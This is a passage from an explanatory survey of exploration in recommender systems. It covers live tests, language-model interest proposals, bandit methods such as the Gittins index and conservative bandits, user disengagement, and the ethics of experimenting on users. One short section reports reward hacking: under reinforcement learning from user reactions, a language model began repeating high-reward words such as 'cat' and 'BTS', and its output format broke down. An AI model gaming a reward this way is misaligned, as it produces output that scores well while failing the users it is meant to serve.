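In live tests, too, more random recommendations produced no significant gain in the platform's main measure of enjoyment, while the bonus did. Users who received the bonus system engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened over six weeks. Chen and colleagues then added a marker to the system to identify which past items had been discoveries. In a two-week test, this brought users back on more days and turned more casual users (those active on one to four days in a fortnight) into regular ones.

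Some of these discoveries were not hidden preferences. The live test counted a topic as new if the user had not engaged with it for seven days. In the past data, 19% of cases met that condition, but only 12% involved a topic the user had not engaged with for a year. More than a third of the supposed discoveries were therefore returns to an earlier interest. The widening gap could also mean that exposure was creating tastes as well as revealing them.

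### Broader recommendations on MovieLens

In these tests, the company decided how much to explore. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) gave users some of that control in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. They ran a six-week experiment in late 2022 with 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, and followed them for another three months.

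Some users got an extra row of broad recommendations, drawn from 24 clusters of films. Others got a similar row with a slider that set how varied it was, and a control group kept the old page. The researchers split users in half by how varied their past ratings were.

Users with narrow tastes logged in an average of 8.3 times a month with the slider and 7.0 times with the plain row, compared with 5.7 in the control group, although the difference for the plain row was only marginally significant. Both differences persisted in the three months after the features were removed. During that time, the slider group also looked at more film pages per visit, 2.4 compared with 1.7.

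Results were mixed for users with varied tastes. During the experiment, those with the plain row rated more films than those with the slider (13.4 against 9.2) and added more to their wishlists (1.03 per visit against 0.69). But in the following three months, the plain-row group added fewer (0.52 against 0.88), and their average rating was slightly lower. In a survey answered by 219 people, users with varied tastes were more satisfied with the changes than users with narrow tastes.

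The experiment provides little evidence of hidden preferences. People with narrow tastes visited more often but didn't clearly broaden what they watched, since the films that users rated were about as varied in the new groups as in the control groups. They also used the slider less than once on average. Sun and colleagues compared many groups on eight measures over two periods, so some of the weaker differences may be due to chance. Because they recruited only established users, the results don't show how newcomers would react or who might leave.

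### Language models that propose new interests

The systems described so far learn from a service's own records. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) points out that this keeps even models built to explore in the feedback loop, because they learn only the moves between interests that past users have already made. A language model can draw on general knowledge to suggest other moves.

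*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system on a Google short-video platform. The language model takes two of a user's interests and proposes a new one. An ordinary recommender then picks videos within that interest. The company generates these proposals in advance for each pair of interests, so that it doesn't have to run the language model for every visit.

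Training the language model on more user histories risked bringing the loop back, because the model repeated its training examples about 40% of the time. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning from users' reactions. The model soon began to propose words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys" constantly because they received high rewards. The share of its answers in the right format also fell from over 99% to 2%.

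To solve this, they left the first model unchanged and trained a second one to judge its proposals. The first now produces five times as many proposals, and the second keeps those that users with similar histories have tended to like. In live tests, this increased the share of recommended videos that people watched and the number of interests they engaged with, but made the recommendations slightly less novel. Selecting proposals this way also favours common tastes, so the second model may discard an unusual proposal that would have suited a particular person.

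A newer Google system writes a description of each user's interests and suggests three new ones related to each. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested it for over 30 days on a video platform with billions of users. Watch time rose by 0.04%, as did the number of topics people engaged with. If users averaged 20 topics each, that would be one extra topic for every 125 users. The number of users with several lasting interests rose by 0.03%.

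These effects may be small partly because videos from the proposed interests appeared 40.91% less often than videos from existing ones, as a separate ranking model still selected which videos to show. When they did appear, people were 13.6% more likely to watch them. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model found tastes the old system had missed. But the ranking model let through only the suggestions it rated highly, and people might have been less likely to watch the ones it blocked. Overall, the proposed interests led to about a third fewer views than the existing ones.

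Two shopping services have also reported results. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) used a language model to find surprising products, which increased clicks by 29.56% and transactions by 27.6%, with little effect on overall revenue. In a longer test, total transaction volume rose by 0.98%. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested suggestions of new interests on 10% of the users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. No gain exceeded 0.3%, but users' reactions to the new interests became training data, which let the app's other recommendation methods pick up those interests too.

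Dewu's language model used people's searches from the previous 30 days. Searches are useful evidence because people can search for things the system has never shown them. Google's newer system instead bases every suggestion on videos the person has already watched, so it will probably miss tastes unrelated to those videos.

### Reusing high scores at Taobao

The most recent large test suggests that the choice of which unfamiliar items to try matters a great deal. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested random candidates from unfamiliar categories for the video feed of the Chinese shopping service Taobao. The number of new categories people encountered rose by only 0.12%, which was not statistically significant. These candidates apparently still had to get past the ranking model, so the test may measure the effect of random nominations more than that of random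 recommendations.

The researchers did better with items that the ranking model had scored highly but that were left out for lack of space. They collected these items over 30 days and kept only those from categories that the user had not seen for 15 days. People then encountered 3.47% more new categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end. With only one day of saved items, the gain in new categories was 0.55%, which was not statistically significant.

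The 3.47% measures what people saw, not whether they liked it. The rise in completed videos is better evidence that the choices suited them, but the method can find hidden preferences only among items that the system already scored highly and had not yet shown. If the system wrongly gives a genre a low score, as the music assistant did with B, the method leaves it out again. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the ranking model's blind spots.

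They also found that the model overestimated clicks on unfamiliar categories by 14.7%, compared with 4.2% for familiar ones. It can still be true that systems underestimate what they neglect. The researchers could compare predictions with clicks only for items that people had seen, and the system mostly shows items with high predictions, so the comparison left out most of the underestimated items.

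### What the signals measure

All these results depend on what the service counts as success. A click shows that a title or picture attracted someone, and a completed video shows that they did not stop it. Predicted satisfaction comes closer to what people value, but it extends some users' survey answers to everyone else, and may be least reliable for people with unusual tastes. None of these measures what a person would choose if they knew all the options and had time to think.

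Exploration cannot correct an error in the signal itself. Suppose the music assistant counts an evening as a success if the listener lets the music play to the end. The listener does this on 85% of evenings with A, which makes good background noise, and on 75% with B. If asked the next day, they would say they were glad of the choice on 60% of evenings with A and 80% with B. An assistant that explores perfectly will learn both completion rates and settle on A.

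If v(a) is how often the listener is glad of option a, the lasting loss per evening is

$$v(a^{*}) - v(a_{s})$$

where a* is the option they are most often glad of and aₛ is the one with the highest completion rate. Here the loss is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, exactly as large as in the original trap. But a few more trials of B could free the assistant from that trap, whereas here every further trial makes it more confident that A is the right choice.

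The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy paper on recommender systems, argues that engagement alone does not show that recommendations serve people's long-term interests. It recommends relying first on preferences users state through settings and controls. Since only a fraction of people use these, a service can also survey a representative group and predict other users' answers. Surveys of regret can then show whether the system recommends things people wish they had not spent time on.

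For unfamiliar options, when the assistant asks also matters. Before trying B, the listener can only guess whether they will like it, and while it is playing, the assistant sees only that they have not switched it off. If it asks the next day, after several trials, whether they were glad to have heard B, their answer draws on experience and some reflection. Few of the live tests asked people questions like this. Google's 2026 study surveyed thousands of users, and 71% said they were strongly interested in more videos on the topic it showed them, but those topics summarised what they had already been watching.

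## What exploration costs the person and how much is worth it

Live tests can show that exploration benefits a platform over several months. An assistant that serves one person has to decide whether another trial is worth it for that person. The listener bears any loss on the evening of the trial and benefits only later, if the result changes what the assistant plays. The expected improvement in later choices is called the value of information.

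### The price of one trial

Suppose a listener is known to like A on 60% of evenings and the assistant has no data on B, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. B's expected rate is 50%, so playing it once instead of A loses 0.1 liked evenings on average. If the listener dislikes B, the assistant goes back to A. If they like it, the estimate for B rises to two thirds and the assistant switches, gaining an expected 0.067 liked evenings on each later evening. The chance of that is one half, so the expected gain before the trial is 0.033 per later evening, which makes up for the initial loss after three evenings.

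More generally, write θ for B's true rate and H for the number of evenings still to come after the trial. As long as B's expected rate is no higher than A's, the trial is worth making if

$$H \times \left(E\left[\max(0.6,\; E[\theta \mid \text{result}])\right] - 0.6\right) > 0.6 - E[\theta]$$

The left side is the value of the information and the right side is its price.

A bad suggestion may also irritate the listener. Suppose the annoyance of a disliked trial is equivalent to losing an extra 0.5 liked evenings, while a disappointing evening of the usual genre causes no annoyance. The trial's expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.35 liked evenings, and making it up now takes 10.5 evenings. This increase depends on the annoyance being specific to trials. If disliked evenings were equally annoying in every genre, the expected loss and the gain would both rise by half, and making up the loss would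 still take three evenings.

### When one trial cannot change the choice

If the listener has already disliked B once, however, the distribution for B is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. Another trial has an expected loss of 0.27, and even if the listener likes it, B's estimate rises only to one half. The assistant would keep playing A either way, so the value of information from a single trial is zero. An assistant that looks only one step ahead will never try B again, no matter how many evenings remain.

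A series of trials can still be worthwhile. Suppose the assistant plans up to three more trials of B and stops at the first dislike:

| Trial | Chance of getting this far | Expected rate for B | Cost if made | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Under this plan, the listener gives up 0.3 liked evenings on average. The listener likes all three trials with probability 0.1, and B's estimate then reaches two thirds. The expected gain is therefore 0.0067 liked evenings per later evening, which makes up for the loss after about 45 evenings. Counting annoyance at the same rate as before, it takes about 112 evenings, because the plan ends in a disliked trial nine times out of ten.

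A more flexible plan would break even sooner, but no plan can do so in fewer than about 13 evenings. The first trial alone loses 0.27, and even if the assistant could learn B's true rate without any trials, the average gain would be only 0.021 per later evening. The assistant should therefore stay with A for a listener who will use it for a week, but play B again for one who will use it for a year.

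### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins found a way to work out the best plan without comparing every possible sequence of trials. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An option's index is the sure payoff per round that would make a planner indifferent between taking that payoff and being free to try the option for as long as it seems worthwhile. The best policy is to pick, in each round, the option with the highest index.

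In symbols, if rₜ is the reward from playing the option for the t-th time, counting from zero, and each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, the index is

$$G = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t}\right]}$$

where τ is a rule for when to stop, which may depend on the results so far. The "up to three trials, stopping at the first dislike" plan is one such rule. The index uses the best of them all, and so gives an option credit for what a run of good results might lead to.

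Scully and Terenin use an example about boxes to show why looking one step ahead fails. An open box contains 10, and opening either of two closed boxes costs 1. The first contains 14 with probability one half and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise they are empty. The chooser may open as many as they like but keeps the contents of only one. If they could open just one more box, the first would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 against 0.6. But because they can open the other box if the one they try is empty, starting with the second is worth 11.4 and starting with the first 11.3. A box's index is the amount already in hand that would make opening it pointless. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, which gives the right order without comparing sequences.

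For the music assistant, γ can stand for the chance that the listener is still using it the next evening. At γ = 0.75, the listener stays for three more evenings on average. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces part of Gittins's 1979 table, which gives an index of 0.62 for an option with a uniform prior and 0.43 after one dislike. With A worth 0.6, the assistant should try B if it has no evidence about B, but not after one bad evening. The first decision is close, as expected, because a single trial takes three evenings to make up for its expected loss.

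The index rises with patience. When the uncertainty is bell-shaped and γ is very close to 1, the index is approximately the posterior mean plus Φ⁻¹(γ) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For γ = 0.99, this bonus is about 2.3 standard deviations. The best policy for a patient planner therefore looks much like optimism, except that the time horizon sets the size of the bonus.

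The same theory shows that some self-confirming loops result from good planning. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a choice between a sure payoff and an uncertain option, where the best strategy is to experiment until the index falls below the sure payoff and then never again. In the example with γ = 0.75, the assistant abandons B permanently after one dislike. Among listeners who disliked their first evening of B, 16% would like it on more than 60% of evenings, and the best policy never discovers this preference in any of them. If the assistant kept trying B to find it, the whole group would lose more than it would gain in the few evenings they have left.

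The index is optimal only under fairly strict conditions. A trial of one option must carry no information about the others, which rules out most music catalogues. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* lists three more assumptions that are awkward in practice: the trial never ends, each result arrives before the next choice, and choices are not randomized. Without randomization, the index, like UCB1, provides no choice probabilities for reweighting the data. It also treats γ as fixed, which assumes that a listener is equally likely to leave after a good evening and a bad one.

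### When poor suggestions drive people away

Disengagement means that a person leaves, or stops responding, after poor choices by the system. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, looked for it in a large airline's records. Over a year, the airline sent loyalty programme members seven email campaigns suggesting destinations, and everyone got the same suggestions. The researchers used 130,510 customers' clicks in the first five campaigns to estimate how relevant the sixth and seventh were to each person. They then tested whether the relevance of the sixth helped to predict clicks on the seventh.

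Customers were more likely to click on the seventh campaign if the sixth had been more relevant to them. In a logistic regression that included the relevance of both campaigns, the coefficient for the sixth was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.01, so one extra point of past relevance was associated with about 6% higher odds of a click. Bastani and colleagues call the result suggestive because the data are observational. Another reason for caution is that past relevance had a larger coefficient than current relevance (0.02), which is odd if the scores measure only how well a destination suited someone. The scores may also reflect who tends to click on airline emails. In addition, a missing click could mean that a customer had stopped reading the emails or just didn't want to go to that city.

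In their model, each customer has a tolerance, ρ, and a propensity to leave, p. If u(a) is how much the customer can expect to enjoy the recommended product a, then

$$P(\text{leaves} \mid a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u(a) \ge \rho \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a customer has a 10% chance (p = 0.1) of leaving after each intolerable recommendation, the chance that they are still there after 20 of them is 12%. No method can keep every new customer, since the system has to recommend something first and no product suits everyone.

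Standard bandit methods can do much worse than that. Bastani and colleagues prove that for some product ranges, methods such as UCB and Thompson sampling eventually lose every customer. In these ranges, each person tolerates too few products for the system to learn their tastes from those products alone. A method that keeps exploring until it learns them must recommend other products, and eventually one of these drives the person away. A greedy system can also lose every customer, because chance variation in a customer's reactions shifts its estimates and leads it to recommend intolerable products even though it isn't designed to explore. These are worst cases, and the proof that no method can serve everyone no longer holds if customers who leave return within about √T rounds, where T is the total number of rounds.

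Their remedy is to restrict the options in advance. The system uses data on existing customers to pick a set of products that many people find tolerable and that are not too different from one another, then runs an ordinary bandit method within that set. The idea comes from a simplified version of the problem that the Gittins index can solve. This version is equivalent to an old puzzle in which a miner has one machine and several gold mines, each with a different risk of breaking the machine. Under the best policy, the miner may never work the mines that look dangerous at the start.

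In simulations with ten products and up to 100 rounds, restricting Thompson sampling in this way made little difference when p was 1%. When p was 50%, customers stayed twice as long as under the other methods, and when every intolerable recommendation drove the customer away, they stayed 4.1 times as long. Updating the restricted set often as the system learned about the person worsened the results because the reactions were too noisy.

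Restricting the set of products harms people with unusual tastes. If their favourite product is outside the set, the system never offers it, and they may well leave. A wider set would include more people's favourites but would also expose everyone to more bad recommendations. On a music service, for example, a listener's love of an unpopular genre is a hidden preference, and the restriction keeps it hidden by design.

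### A gamble on who the person is

Disengagement does not always favour the cautious choice. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study a service that knows the tastes of several types of user but not which type has just arrived. A user who dislikes a recommendation ends the session, so the service learns only from likes. In their example, half of users belong to each of two types:

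| Always recommend | First type likes it | Second type likes it | Likes per session, first type | Likes per session, second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 95% | 10% | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.55 |
| Category 2 | 79% | 81% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.01 |

A greedy service recommends the second category because 80% of new users like it. Only 52.5% like the first category, but it is the best choice because those who do stay for a very long time. The best policy more than doubles the average, although it loses about half of the users almost at once. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the greedy policy can do worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, and that for a broad class of problems the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations.

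The average doesn't show how unequal the result is. The second type goes from about four liked items to almost none, and the calculation includes no compensation for them. A personal assistant has only one user, so if it misjudges them and they leave, it can't offset the loss with other users' enjoyment.

### Choosing the moment for a trial

If people leave because of a run of bad experiences, the system can reduce the risk by exploring just after a good one. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, let the chance of leaving depend on both the current reaction and the one before it. Their method scores each option by

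$$\hat{\mu}(a) \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln t + 4\ln\ln t}{2\,n(a)}}$$

with a plus sign if the person liked the last item and a minus sign if they didn't. The method is thus optimistic after a like and pessimistic after a dislike. The optimistic rounds provide enough exploration for regret to grow only logarithmically with the number of visits.

An example from Yang and colleagues, in which a user leaves only after two dislikes in a row, shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the best option pleases the user 80% of the time and the system once tries an option that pleases them 60% of the time. By their formulas, the user will like one fewer item on average before leaving if they enjoyed the last one, and five fewer if they didn't. The method assumes that a bad choice does more harm after a dislike than after a like. This seems reasonable for short videos, but perhaps less so for someone who is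 bored with their usual music.

Other models also support caution. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), dissatisfied users may leave and never return, so an exploratory choice can shorten the whole series of interactions as well as spoil one. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) finds that the best policy is more conservative when people are likely to leave and bolder when they are not. When users give feedback, the system should adapt to each user only up to a point, because finding a user's exact limit risks exceeding it.

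The risk of losing someone can also be turned into a price. Cao and Sun (2019), in *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue*, consider a company that sends customers a series of messages. A message brings in r if the customer accepts it, which happens with probability u. After each unwanted message the customer leaves with probability p, which costs the company c. If the company knows these numbers, it should include a message only if

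$$r \cdot u > c \cdot p \cdot (1 - u)$$

Suppose a successful suggestion gives a listener one more liked evening, and a listener who leaves loses 100. If each bad suggestion has a 1% chance of driving them away, the assistant should make only suggestions with more than a 50% chance of success. If the chance of driving them away is 0.1%, about a 9% chance of success is enough. The annoyance penalty of 0.5 used earlier corresponds to a 0.5% chance of losing this listener.

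In practice the company has to learn both the customers' tastes and their patience, and it learns about patience only by sending unwanted messages. Cao and Sun's method is optimistic about both, so it starts by assuming that people are more patient than the data suggest. Its regret per customer shrinks towards zero as more customers arrive, but early customers receive messages that the company would not have sent if it had known what it learns later. The cost c measures only the company's loss, so it leaves out the resentment of customers who dislike every message but stay subscribed.

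### Guaranteeing a share of the usual reward

A designer who doesn't know the price of a bad trial can instead limit the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, start from a default option whose average reward is known and require the system to earn at least a set share of what the default would have earned. The guarantee applies at every moment and not just at the end. If μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the share the system may lose, then after every round t

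$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each round with the default adds αμ₀ to it, and a poor alternative reduces it.

With A as the default and a permitted loss of 10%, each evening of A adds 0.06 to the budget. While the assistant knows nothing about B, it has to allow that the listener may never like it, in which case one evening of B uses up 0.54. The assistant can therefore try B once after nine evenings of A. As the evidence for B improves, the worst plausible case gets better and each trial uses less of the budget. Once the assistant is confident that the listener likes B on at least 54% of evenings, trials no longer reduce the budget.

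In each round, the algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the option that ordinary UCB would pick, calculates a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice, and plays the default if the estimate is negative. Wu and colleagues show that mixing exploration with the default in this way adds much less regret than building up the budget first. Playing only the default until the budget allowed unrestricted exploration would multiply the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 17 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a fixed penalty to the regret, and no method can avoid that penalty entirely. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the guarantee to problems where the options have features, so that trying one song also improves the worst-case estimate for similar songs.

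The guarantee suits preference learning because it sets a limit that a person can understand, such as "at most one evening in ten worse off". But the limit applies to average enjoyment, so it doesn't rule out one dreadful evening. It is also set relative to the default, so a listener stuck with A is guaranteed only 90% of A's 60%, no matter how much they might have enjoyed B.

*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (2026) offers a stricter guarantee, using a form of Thompson sampling that stays with a trusted default until the evidence justifies a change. Under the paper's model, the probability of ever leaving the default is at most a chosen number, and so is the expected loss from leaving, on a normalised scale. The method forces no exploration. In tests on recorded data, its average rank was 9.72 among 17 methods. This rule makes sense when the default is known to be good, but when a person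 has a hidden preference, staying with the default can prevent the system from discovering it.

### Settling for good enough

Besides using guarantees to limit how fast it explores, a system can limit how far it explores by satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing something satisfactory when looking for the best would take too long. Russo and Van Roy (2018) show in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* that popular methods can search for far too long because they aim only at the best option.

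Their simplest example has a huge number of options, each with a fixed reward anywhere between 0 and 1, and one try reveals an option's reward exactly. Thompson sampling almost never repeats a choice, because one of the many untried options is nearly always better than everything it has found, so it earns about 0.5 per round indefinitely. A satisficing version sticks with the first option it finds with a reward of at least 1 − ε, and finding one takes 1/ε tries on average.

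The best ε depends on how long the person will stay. Searching loses about half a point per try, or 1/(2ε) in all, and settling loses about ε/2 in every later round. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the total loss is smallest at ε = √(1 − γ). For someone who will stay for about 100 rounds (γ = 0.99), the system should accept anything in the top tenth, for a total loss of about 10 points, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. For someone who will stay for ten, it should accept anything in the top third.

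Real reactions are noisier than this, and Russo and Van Roy extend the method to options that take several tries to judge. The main difficulty in preference learning is knowing what counts as good enough. An assistant that settles for any genre the listener enjoys on 60% of evenings stops at A and never finds B, while one with a standard of 75% keeps looking. A listener who has never heard anything better than A may not know to ask for the higher standard.

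### How much novelty people want

All these rules need some idea of how people react to exploration, and the evidence for that is thin. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, look for the point at which more exploration stops helping a person. If E is the level of exploration and U is how much the person gets out of it, someone has reached saturation when

$$\frac{\partial\, E[U]}{\partial E} \le 0$$

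They ran four recommendation models on past data from MovieLens and Last.fm. They measured exploration mainly by how evenly the recommendations were spread across kinds of content, and usefulness mainly by whether the recommendations included the next item the person chose.

More varied recommendations often brought little or no gain. On Last.fm, as variety increased, usefulness fell steadily for one model and rose then levelled off for another. People with short histories reached saturation earlier than people with long ones, which would mean that giving everyone the same level of exploration is hardest on newcomers.

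However, the study is weak evidence about what people can tolerate, because the users never saw the recommendations and so could not have tired of them. A list that covers more kinds of content has less room for each, so it tends to miss the next choice of someone who sticks to one genre, even if they would have enjoyed the rest. The finding about newcomers may also be partly due to chance, because Ayiku and colleagues place a person's saturation point at the first step where usefulness fails to rise, and random ups and downs are larger for people with little data.

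*Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Dingjan, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft, describes a smaller study that asked people directly. It was done with Muziekweb, a Dutch music library that encourages its users to broaden their tastes. Thirty-five users answered questions about their favourite genres, how well they knew them and how curious they were. They then chose between three sets of albums in each of three rounds. One set was fitted to their answers, one was fitted to the same answers with a single answer changed to an extreme value, and one was random. They also marked the albums in their chosen set that didn't suit them for discovering new music.

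The 35 participants clearly preferred the personalised sets. On average, they marked 1.16 albums as unfit in those sets and 3.54 in random ones, even though the figure for random sets comes only from rounds in which people had liked the random set best. Matching the albums to how well the person already knew the genre mattered most. Adapting the share of unfamiliar albums to the person made less difference, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.053). How far a suggestion is from what someone knows may therefore matter more than how many unfamiliar ones they get, though the sample is too small to be sure.

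Users could also adjust a slider for how adventurous the albums should be, where 50 was the system's prediction for them. They chose 55 on average. Dingjan points out that people are curious about what lies beyond a default, so the higher average doesn't show that the predictions were too cautious. The participants had also volunteered, without pay, to spend about 45 minutes on a study of musical discovery. Someone who just wants background music while cooking would probably set the slider lower.

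### Health apps that count the burden

Some health apps use algorithms that account for the burden of bothering people. HeartSteps is a series of trials of a phone app that suggests a short walk or a break from sitting. In the first trial, which lasted six weeks, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion. Suggestions increased people's steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average, but the effect faded over the weeks. Each message may therefore make the next one less effective. An ordinary bandit method doesn't account for this effect because it uses only the immediate result.

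A later version used Thompson sampling to decide, five times a day, whether to send a suggestion. The designers added a measure of "dosage", a running total of recent messages in which older ones counted for less. Before sending a message, the algorithm compared the message's expected immediate benefit with an estimate of how much it would weaken the person's response to later ones. If someone had received many messages recently, a suggestion needed a higher expected benefit to be worth sending.

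Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, includes the burden of its messages in its reward. Twice a day for ten weeks, it chose whether to send a message. The reward was based on how long the person brushed, minus a penalty if they had already received many messages. Part of the penalty applied only to people who had been brushing well, since they had less to gain from a reminder. The designers estimated the burden themselves instead of using participants' reports, so the algorithm could limit it only as well as they had estimated it.

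Both apps also kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1. In Oralytics it had to stay between 20% and 80%, so over 140 occasions each person would get between 28 and 112 messages on average, whatever the algorithm had learned about them. The upper limit protects people from getting too many messages if the algorithm wrongly estimates that messages help. The lower limit ensures that someone who ignored the first few messages still gets others and can show that they have begun to respond. With both limits, no recorded choice needs a weight above 5 when researchers reweight the data to judge other policies. But someone who is only irritated by the messages still receives about 28 of them, mostly for the benefit of the research and later users.

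## The ethics of experimenting on users

Unlike people who join a health trial, most users of a recommender system that explores have not agreed to take part in an experiment and don't know that some of its suggestions are trials.

Exploration also differs from the usual company experiment, the A/B test, in which a team picks two versions, the share of users who will see each, and an end date. An exploring system may run indefinitely, and it chooses what each person gets without an employee deciding, for example, that a particular listener will hear genre B tonight.

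Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. They ask how such systems are designed, how they affect users and why some common safeguards may not work on them. They consider these questions urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport and healthcare. Review is one safeguard that is hard to apply. A board can read the plan for an A/B test before it starts, but an exploring system has no list of trials to submit, because each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

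Bird and colleagues apply three principles from research ethics: protect people's autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute that risk fairly. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar list from medical ethics: autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good. Critics of the medical version have long complained that it gives no general method for ranking the principles when they conflict. They conflict all the time in exploration, because a trial that may help a user later usually makes things slightly worse for that user now, and is run without asking them.

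### The case for exploring and the case against

A system that never explores also harms users, and does so very unevenly. In the music example, the greedy rule's loss falls almost entirely on a minority of listeners, whereas UCB1 spreads a similar total loss over everyone. A listener who didn't know whether they would be in that minority would have good reason to prefer UCB1. Listeners in the minority also can't easily complain, because they don't know what they are missing. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that an effective recommender generally has to actively reduce its uncertainty about people, by exploring or by asking them.

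But a listener can have good reason to accept an experiment without having accepted it. The experiment also involves some deception. If the assistant plays B under the heading "chosen for you", the listener will assume that B is its best guess at what they will enjoy, when its estimate is higher for A. And the loss comes tonight, while the benefit is uncertain and may go to somebody else.

These objections are weak for music because the listener can skip the song, and a general notice that the assistant sometimes experiments would remove most of the deception.

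Suppose an assistant helps patients choose between two approved blood pressure drugs. One patient once complained of tiredness, so the assistant has inferred that they would do anything to avoid it, and never mentions the drug that works better but causes more tiredness. This mistake could harm the patient far more than a bad music recommendation would, so the case for correcting it is stronger. But the assistant could not defensibly recommend the other drug just to see how the patient reacts, because the patient relies on the recommendation being its best judgement and some of the possible harm is irreversible. It should instead describe both drugs and ask which the patient prefers.

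A financial assistant should not test how well a retired client would cope with losses by moving their savings into shares. It can instead show them what a 30% fall would do to their income and ask whether they could live with it. Their answer is only a prediction, so the next step might be a small investment that the client agrees to and can later sell. High stakes make it more important to discover a hidden preference, but they rule out doing so secretly.

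### Exploring for a person and exploring on them

A trial is for a user's own benefit if the system would still make it with that person as its only user. In the earlier example, a first trial of B is in a listener's interest only if they will stay for more than three further evenings. A listener with only one evening left after the trial loses 0.067 liked evenings on balance. But if the result also improved the choices for a thousand later listeners by 0.001 liked evenings each, they would gain one liked evening in total, and a service that maximised total enjoyment would go ahead with the trial.

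In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because the system passes over the option that looks best only for their benefit. This description fits a website that serves each visitor once. With a personal assistant, the future user is normally the same person, who accepts a less promising option now in exchange for better recommendations later. Many services fall between these cases, because one trial informs both the person's own recommendations and everyone else's.

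Experimenting on one user to benefit others can be fair. A listener with one evening left on a music service has probably enjoyed songs that the service found by trying them on other people. But this defence works only if users take turns being experimented on, and minimising total regret does not require this.

### Who bears the burden

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) measures how much people can gain from others' exploration. One of its examples is a restaurant review site. A diner who learns only from their own meals has regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of visits. A free rider who watches such a diner can keep their total regret below a fixed limit, however often they eat out. If the other diner's method of choosing works well, the free rider only needs to see how often that diner visits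 each restaurant, not the ratings.

Free riding becomes harder when tastes differ. In a second model, each diner gives their own weight to features such as noise or vegetarian dishes. The free rider must know the other diners' tastes and ratings, and the guarantee holds only if the free rider's weights can be built from a modest combination of theirs. Someone with a hidden preference about a feature that matters to nobody else gets no such guarantee, and may have to do the exploring that people with common tastes can leave to others.

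A central system can also choose who explores. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider two groups who share one poor option. Each group also has a better option of its own, worth 0.5 more than the shared one to the first group and 0.7 more to the second. Someone has to try the shared option often enough to establish that it is poor. The total loss is smallest if the first group does this, because its members give up less each time. In a simulation with 3,000 rounds, a standard form of UCB left this exploration to the first group, and the second group almost stopped exploring after about 200 rounds. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves the exploring to the group with the worse alternative, because that group has less to lose.

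Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It compares each group's regret, R, with the regret the group would have had if the system had learned from that group alone, and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{g} \ln\left(R^{g}_{\text{alone}} - R^{g}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is what group g gains from learning together with the others. As any group's gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the formula never selects a policy that leaves a group with no gain. In the simulation, sharing the burden this way raised total regret by 4.7%.

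Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. The table gives the long-run regret from wrong doses for three racial groups, in relative units.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
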